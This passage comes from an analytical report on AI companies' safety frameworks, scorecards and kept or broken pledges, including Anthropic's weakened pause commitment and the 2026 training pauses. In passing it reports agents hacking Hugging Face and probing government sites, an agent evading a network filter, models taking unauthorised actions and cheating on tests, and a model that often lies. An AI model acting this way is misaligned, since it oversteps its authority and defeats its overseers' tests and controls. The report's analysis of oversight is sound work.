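| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
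| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The order at the top depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its governance score, and without that dimension OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. The median of 18% also slightly overstates how well companies are doing, since it covers only those that published a framework. Mistral, Zhipu AI and four others had promised one at the Seoul summit but hadn't produced it. Counting those six as zeros would lower the median to 13.5%.

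The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best performer among the twelve on each criterion. Suppose there were only two companies, Alder and Birch, and two equally weighted criteria. Alder has a powerful risk officer but hardly mentions its risk tolerance, so it scores 90% and 10%, an average of 50%. Birch scores 10% for its risk officer and 50% for its risk tolerance, an average of 30%. A company that combined Alder's risk officer with Birch's risk tolerance would average 70%. For the actual twelve companies, the peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median score.

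Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could promise much more than they do, because each additional commitment has already been made by at least one company. The case is strongest for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies could copy. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, and the researchers suggest that good methods may not exist yet.

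The ceiling probably overstates what a frontier developer could take on, though. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with weaker models can more easily make ambitious promises because it is less likely to have to act on them. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, also raised the governance ceiling by scoring 90% for its risk committee, a criterion on which no other company got more than 25%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose. Marking errors that would cancel out in an average also raise the ceiling, because the best of twelve scores will often be one where the marker was generous.

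Some of the weakest scores are for efforts to find previously unknown risks. Nine of the twelve companies score 0%, and the other three score at most 10%. Companies test for the dangers they have already listed, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but hardly any framework describes a process for finding others. OpenAI's first framework did promise a "dedicated workstream" for new categories of risk, so companies had at least one example of what to write.

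No company scores as much as 25% on defining its risk tolerance either. SaferAI's example of a good definition is a limit such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But neither company says what probability of such an event it would accept. Alder would do rather well by comparison, because it set a 1% limit on dangerous requests that get through. No real company scored above 10% on measurable standards for safeguards against misuse.

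For loss of control, SaferAI looked for measures that give positive evidence that a model won't cause harm even if it has dangerous capabilities. The median score is 6%. OpenAI scores highest at 30%, mostly for listing what such measures would have to achieve. Anthropic promises to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but gives no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind describes research in progress. Nobody has a proven method, so a framework may be vague because the company is being honest about what it knows.

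Companies can't blame the gaps in governance on a lack of knowledge. Eight of the twelve companies score 0% on having an executive risk officer, and all twelve score 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. They could close these gaps by appointing an officer and writing a few paragraphs of policy. Anthropic scores 75% on the first measure because its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on training and deployment, although it isn't clear whether the officer is there to make decisions or to challenge them.

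The frameworks do better at explaining how companies decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten companies scoring at least 50%. Amazon spends almost three pages describing how it protects model weights, including its encryption standards. It scores 74% for these protections, while xAI and Naver score zero.

### The AI Safety Index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, press reports and benchmark results. They also surveyed each company on matters that companies seldom publish, such as protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades. The experts included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng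 of Renmin University of China. Each expert graded only domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain results.

Risk assessment covers the tests companies have run on their current models. The current harms category covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use. The reviewers judged safety frameworks on SaferAI's four dimensions. Existential safety covers preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance mostly covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. Information sharing ranges from publishing a model's standing instructions to lobbying on safety laws.

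| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
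| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Six of the nine companies fail on existential safety, and none gets above a D+. The reviewers credited the companies for their efforts. Much of their research is on understanding what happens inside a model or monitoring the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But the reviewers objected that "detection is not prevention". A company that catches a model planning something dangerous still needs a way to stop it, and a more capable model may be harder to catch.

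Some of the Future of Life Institute's advice to individual companies matches what SaferAI found using a different method. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews test results, but only 50% for the group's power to challenge management, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the group. It also wants OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before staff use a model widely, rather than afterwards. It remains unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted, which is partly why SaferAI gave the company 12% for governance.

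Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey, and all five ranked above the four companies that didn't. Careful companies may have less to hide, but answering can also raise a company's score, because it lets the company supply evidence in its own favour and because taking part is one of the 37 indicators. This effect could matter most in the middle of the table, where Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't respond, scored 0.87, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

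The reviewers had considerable discretion. For safety frameworks, they gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- and DeepSeek an F, although none of them has published a framework and the institute says the three companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index came out in December 2024 and graded six companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, according to United Nations University. The others got D+ or lower and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The next table adds the numerical scores from the summer 2025 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), and from the institute's latest scorecard.

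| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

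Letter grades make some changes look larger than they were. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C between the last two editions, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02, and its score rose over the whole year. Among the seven companies in both summer editions, the average score rose from 1.40 to 1.47. Without xAI, whose score almost halved, the average rose from 1.43 to 1.60.

This is slow progress by the pace test, since METR's measure of task length rose roughly sixteenfold between February 2025 and May 2026. Task lengths can't be converted into grades, but the reviewers grade against fixed standards, so a large improvement in safety practice should have raised the scores. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, is more hopeful about the Index's influence. He told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions"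 at the companies.

Grades are also hard to compare over time because the indicators and the reviewers have changed. The latest edition adds two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, which may have contributed to xAI's fall. xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition. The panel in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) included Yoshua Bengio, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Jessica Newman, who are no longer on it.

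On 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page listed the summer edition among its recent projects but no later edition. The two previous winter editions came out in December.

### How far the rankings agree

Five companies appear in both reviews. On safety frameworks alone, the Index ranks them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI. SaferAI's order is the same, except that Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Two random orderings of five companies would agree at least this closely one time in 24.

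But the reviews aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI and also used SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers gave the grades. The agreement therefore shows that different people reach similar conclusions when they ask similar questions of similar evidence. It would be stronger evidence if the reviewers had started with different questions. The two groups did read different versions of some frameworks. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, for example, while the Index covers its February 2026 replacement.

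Reviews disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind because some grade only the companies' frameworks, while others also look at what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues, who graded the frameworks, gave Meta credit for describing concrete scenarios in which its models could cause a catastrophe, and for more detailed promises about monitoring after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The broader reviews put Google DeepMind well ahead. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that includes safety research, gave it 20% and Meta 5%. In the Index as a whole, Google DeepMind scored 2.01 points and Meta 1.32. So Google DeepMind seems to do more for safety than it promises, at least compared with Meta.

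### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is less ambitious. It measures how much companies disclose about their main models, not how good the models are. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 score of 37, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

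Part of the fall may be due to the researchers changing the indicators and adding companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If ten companies average 58 points and two newcomers with 14 points each join them, the average drops to about 51 even if none of them discloses less. But the researchers also found that companies disclose less about training data, computing power, and what happens to their models after release.

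Outsiders can't check a company's promise about monitoring if they don't know what the company monitors. Anthropic's results vary with what a review covers. Its best grade in the AI Safety Index is a B+ for information sharing, which credits it for publishing its models' standing instructions and a description of how the models should behave. In the transparency index, which also covers data and computing power, Anthropic ranks only in the middle.

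Counting disclosures is more objective than grading safety, but it can still reward the wrong thing. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, complained that GPT-4 got half of the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics" in an early edition of the index. In its view, OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made the model. EleutherAI also thought the index favoured companies that host their own models, because so many of its questions were about moderating hosted services. But companies that release their models' weights aren't necessarily open about everything else. Meta and DeepSeek both let people download models, and both scored low in the 2025 edition.

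### Would better grades mean less risk?

SaferAI's scores measure what a company has promised in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can't show whether the company keeps those promises, and they note that xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised to share. Some companies may do more than they publish, in which case the scores understate their practices. The Future of Life Institute also assesses companies' conduct, but it has to assume that official company reports are true. It doesn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

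A company's rank can also be a poor guide to how its models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on tests by Gray Swan, a safety start-up, of whether models exploit loopholes to get a good score. Google DeepMind ranks third in the Index, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of the tests, compared with 0.8% for an OpenAI model.

SaferAI's scores don't depend on whether a promise is strict enough either. If Alder raised its threshold from a twofold to a tenfold gain in novices' success, it would accept far more risk, but its score would stay the same because the threshold would be just as measurable.

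With 65 criteria, an overall score can also hide low scores on the ones people care about most. Anthropic scored 50% for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall short, in the version that still contained a pause commitment. If that criterion has average weight, a fall to zero would lower Anthropic's overall score by less than one point. The Index's reviewers took the matter more seriously, writing that the retreat from such pledges by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still has the best grade in that domain, a B-.

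Small differences in scores shouldn't carry much weight. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the dimensions, a second scored governance, and two more checked the results. The line between "partially addressed" at 25% and "moderately addressed" at 50% is a matter of judgement, and deciding three such cases differently, on criteria of average weight, would be enough to swap Anthropic and OpenAI in the ranking. Readers can look up SaferAI's reasons and disagree with them, but the Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether all the reviewers agreed on a C or half gave an A and half an F.

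Both graders also have views about regulation. SaferAI's researchers argue that outsiders can hardly judge the companies without independent oversight or more specific, binding commitments. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent members of its panel share significant concerns about advanced AI. Some indicators reflect such views. A company gets credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Reviewers also consider what the company has done to influence safety laws. A company that opposed such laws for the reasons Frazier gives could lose marks, however carefully it tested its models. But these are two of ten indicators in one of six domains, so they can't explain much of the gap between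 Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33.

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises its open-weight approach, in which the businesses that use its models build in the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as the one on protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, because a developer has little control over what people do with downloaded weights. But open weights don't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and the reviewers marked Mistral down for far more than releasing its weights.

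SaferAI's benchmark is a version of the industry test, so anyone who thinks of AI as ordinary software will find it too demanding. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such new documents. They reply that older industries could learn from their accidents, while some AI accidents might be irreversible. This is a good reason to want strong risk management early, but it doesn't show that the methods banks and airlines use would catch a model that hides its capabilities.

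Whether a median of 18% is bad also depends on what the frameworks are for. Vague phrases such as "as appropriate" may be sensible in a framework that helps a company's own staff learn to manage unfamiliar risks, because a rigid promise can turn out to be a mistake. But they make a framework nearly useless to outsiders trying to hold the company to account. Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks are better suited to learning than to accountability, while new laws increasingly rely on them for accountability. California can now fine a company for violating its own framework, which gives lawyers a reason to remove the firm wording that SaferAI scores highly.

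It is much less certain that better frameworks lead to fewer disasters. Stelling and colleagues say that raising the median to the peer ceiling could improve safety substantially, but this assumes that better frameworks go with lower risk. Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, said at its release that the gap between technological progress and "our ability to implement effective safeguards" remained a critical challenge, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A company can have an exemplary framework and still lack effective safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect even a perfect framework to do little against misuse, since they think the main defences belong outside the model.

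Comparing scores with incidents wouldn't soon show whether better frameworks make companies safer. OpenAI has the second-best framework on SaferAI's scale, yet its agents carried out the unauthorised hacks of 2026. That may reflect the agents' capability rather than a weakness in the framework, since OpenAI builds some of the most capable agents, which can do things that a model from Cohere or Naver might not be able to do. A fair comparison would need companies with similar models and different frameworks, and only a handful of companies are at the frontier.

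## Whether companies kept their promises

It is easier to find out whether a company kept a promise than whether the promise made anyone safer. But it is often unclear whether companies kept their promises, because they do much of the promised work out of public view.

### The 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) audited all 16 companies that made the eight White House commitments. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words. For example, the promise to share information became four indicators, one of which is whether the company shares information with governments. A company got a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

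The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. Membership probably earned them points directly, since two of the indicators are about having a forum for sharing information.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero (Meta, Inflection and all nine companies that signed after the first round in July 2023). The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned about 8 of a possible 15 points.

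Wang and colleagues gave no point whenever they found no evidence, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights without saying so. They think this is fair because the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency. But only the commitment on public reporting obliges a company to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against thieves and disloyal employees. If all eleven companies had done everything they promised without disclosing it, the true average for weight security would be about 85%. Some of the eleven largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

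Missing evidence can distort the overall score in the same way. Suppose Alder met 24 of the 30 indicators but published evidence for only 16 of them. It would score 53%, even though it had kept 80% of its promises.

Other features of the method raise scores. Wang and colleagues took companies' documents at face value and used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis, so a company could earn points for a security programme it has described but barely implemented. Some indicators are also easy to satisfy. For example, a company that "advances AI safety research" gets one point whether it employs five safety researchers or five hundred. The 53% is best read as the share of promises that companies have shown some evidence of keeping, and the share they actually kept could be higher or lower.

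The audit also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because some companies would have tested their models anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies making such promises should report within about six months on what they have done about each one, especially what they changed, and that the promises should state what evidence would count as keeping them. The 2023 text neither requires such a report nor states what evidence would count. Its scope also changed between rounds. It first covered models more powerful than any on the market, but for the eight companies that signed in September 2023, it covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

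Promises can also become harder to find. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the company deleted several of the 2023 commitments from its transparency pages, apparently without notice. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, spotted the deletion. This doesn't prove that Anthropic stopped keeping those commitments, and the company still has a page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026. But that page is self-reported, like nearly all the documents in the audit.

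### What followed the Seoul summit

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, which is easy to check. xAI published a draft by the deadline, but it was mostly placeholders. Its fuller version came in August, six months late, according to Gallagher. Six other signatories still had no framework when SaferAI reviewed the field later that year.

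There is much less evidence on whether companies kept the more important promise, which was to stay within the thresholds. Gallagher notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited. Most of what outsiders know comes from disputes over particular models and documents.

### Four disputed cases

Gallagher describes four such disputes, which The Midas Project has documented. The group looks for failures, so its cases can't show how often companies follow their rules. The companies' replies also come from Gallagher's account.

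In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as "High" in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says in the introduction to its safety report that it is activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledges that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards only for models that can also work on their own over long periods. Two outside critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

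OpenAI's reading also makes a safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to evaluate. OpenAI could have assumed that the condition was met until it had a reliable test. It did something similar for cybersecurity, where it applied the "High" label as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

The Google dispute concerns the 12 February 2026 update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. Google later said that it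 had done additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, which would mean that people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

Her inference is plausible but unproven, and the case against Google doesn't depend on it. The promise is about performance, and a score that more than doubles is a material increase even if the underlying model is the same. Google's second answer is better than its first, because in the passage Gallagher quotes, Google promised an evaluation and didn't mention publication. If Google ran adequate tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise, but outsiders can't verify that without the results.

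xAI had the clearest rule of the four companies. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company replied that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. As Gallagher states the rule, it has no such exception. She adds that a coding agent may carry a greater risk of loss of control than a chatbot, since it acts on computer systems and doesn't only talk.

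xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she also places it just below the threshold, so it is presumably the share of lies. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a result by about three points in either direction, so a score of 49% can't show that the model's true rate is below 50%. It would still comply with the rule. The rule itself also tolerates a model that lies in almost half of its answers on the test.

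The fourth case involves no broken promise. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so only the less detailed one has legal force. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the framework because it is so easy to follow. She quotes no reply from the company. Anthropic's transparency page lists both documents under a single heading on risk assessment and mitigation, which suggests that the company sees them as complementary.

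OpenAI, Google and xAI all defended themselves by arguing that the rule didn't apply to the model in question or that the model didn't need new tests. Each company wrote its own rule and interpreted it after building the model. OpenAI may honestly have meant something narrower than it wrote, and a court would at least hear that argument. No independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

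### How the pause commitment weakened

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause if a model reached a listed capability before the matching safeguard was in place. Gallagher, a severe critic of the company, calls this the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, centres on roadmaps for safety work and reports on risk, according to the company's own page (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

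That condition removes most of the old promise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a significant lead means six months, Anthropic would rarely have one, so the policy would rarely require it to pause. If every company adopted the same condition, at most one could be required to pause at any time, and none would be required to when the race was close.

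People at Anthropic gave two main reasons. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky cited the pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while rivals kept building.

Both reasons have some force. In Gan's race model, one laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. And a policy that punishes a company for alarming findings gives it a motive not to look for them. If Karnofsky is right, a softer policy could produce more candid reports. There is a little support for this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), a critic of the change, says that risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI often contain things that are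 embarrassing for the companies or very alarming. Supporters of such policies had also hoped from the start that governments would turn common practices into law, and that didn't require every promise to be unbreakable.

Mowshowitz was still dismayed by the new version. He conceded in his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change its policy. But he thought softly binding commitments had been good for safety as long as the company treated breaking them as a serious matter. He wrote that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent", and that people can only choose whether to trust Anthropic's leaders.

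Gallagher partly agrees with Kaplan about why the old policy failed. She thinks its requirements were sound and that it failed because it applied only to Anthropic. They therefore disagree less about why the company gave way than about what should happen next. If competition makes a commitment to pause unilaterally too hard to keep, a company's next voluntary commitment will have the same weakness unless it is much easier to keep.

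### The pauses and delays of 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless held back models and training in 2026.

OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, stayed on hold until 28 August.

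During a training run on 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

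At the end of the month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

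Anthropic's restraint began earlier, when it held back its model Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so (cited in Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*). That summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unauthorised actions in tests. It stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported at the start of September that most reinforcement learning had resumed. Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

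On 30 November, Amodei announced further delays, and press reports disagreed about what was being delayed. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in general release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the six weeks to the latest model's public release and its use by employees. KTVU reported a delay in training. Amodei's essay describes three different delays, and the six weeks apply only to the one in the first row of the table.

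| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of model weights and the model's alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers, which detect harmful requests, weren't yet good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While testing continued | To strengthen monitoring and controls |

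Pre-training is the initial stage of training, so the first delay concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation. He says that no incident prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He also calls six weeks "very substantial". If the gap of a few months between American rivals means three months, the delay is nearly half of it. The delay is also between an eighth and a quarter of the six to twelve months by which he thinks American models lead Chinese ones.

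The delay also comes at a time of unusually fast progress. METR recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week pause holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have in 2025, but the company can also catch up sooner.

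Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related projects, and is moving more than 100 others. It also says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days, on a trial basis, before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as his own company's.

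Tech Trenches doubts that the delay matters much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. Meanwhile, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blog also says that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. That makes the November announcement less new but the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something.

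The cost of the delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors as a whole don't seem to have been alarmed. But an index provider added the shares to its global indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise doesn't show how much the essay affected the price.

Others think the delay is real but far too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project calls the essay a step in the right direction, but argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about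 the years required, a six-week delay hardly changes the risk, even if the company is sincere.

### Promises and reversible choices

Companies had not promised to make most of these pauses. Anthropic delayed training even though its policy no longer required it to pause in a close race. OpenAI's pause in early August comes closest to keeping a promise. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards while a "Critical" model is being developed, and the company stopped internal work that lacked them as soon as it could no longer rule out that level. OpenAI classified Astra as "Critical" on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough, which OpenAI also judged for itself.

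A promise matters most when the company would rather not keep it. Suppose each week of delay costs a hypothetical company, Alder, $500 million, and its board thinks finishing the safety work is worth $4 billion to the company. Alder will wait up to eight weeks even without a promise. If the work takes 20 weeks, waiting costs $10 billion, and Alder will do it only if breaking its promise would cost at least $6 billion in lost customers, departing staff or penalties. Someone who watched Alder wait six weeks would know that it values safety at $3 billion or more, but not whether it would still wait in week nine.

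The pauses of 2026 count against the view that companies always put speed first, because OpenAI gave up a planned release and Anthropic gave up part of its lead. They are much weaker evidence of what either company would do if safeguards took a year, because the Mythos pause lasted about four months and most of the others with a known length lasted weeks.

A promise to pause will still bind a company after several weeks only if it states in advance what triggers the pause and what must be true before work resumes. Outsiders must also be able to check these conditions, and breaking the promise must have serious consequences for the company. Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy named triggers and safeguards, but Anthropic judged whether they had been met and could rewrite the policy. The November delay has a starting point and a minimum length, but its end depends on whether Anthropic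 is satisfied with its progress by January.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also contains a much larger promise, in brackets. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, and no test result would force them to change their minds. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he would notice if he were wrong, or why he would then stop.

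Amodei answers such doubts partly by arguing that good examples spread. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they tell this to the companies they turned down, as he asks them to, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but a recent case fits it. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. He doesn't think example is enough, and he wants binding law because a single company that ignored the standards could endanger everyone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the same commercial pressures. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and he doesn't want the industry to be trusted to police itself.

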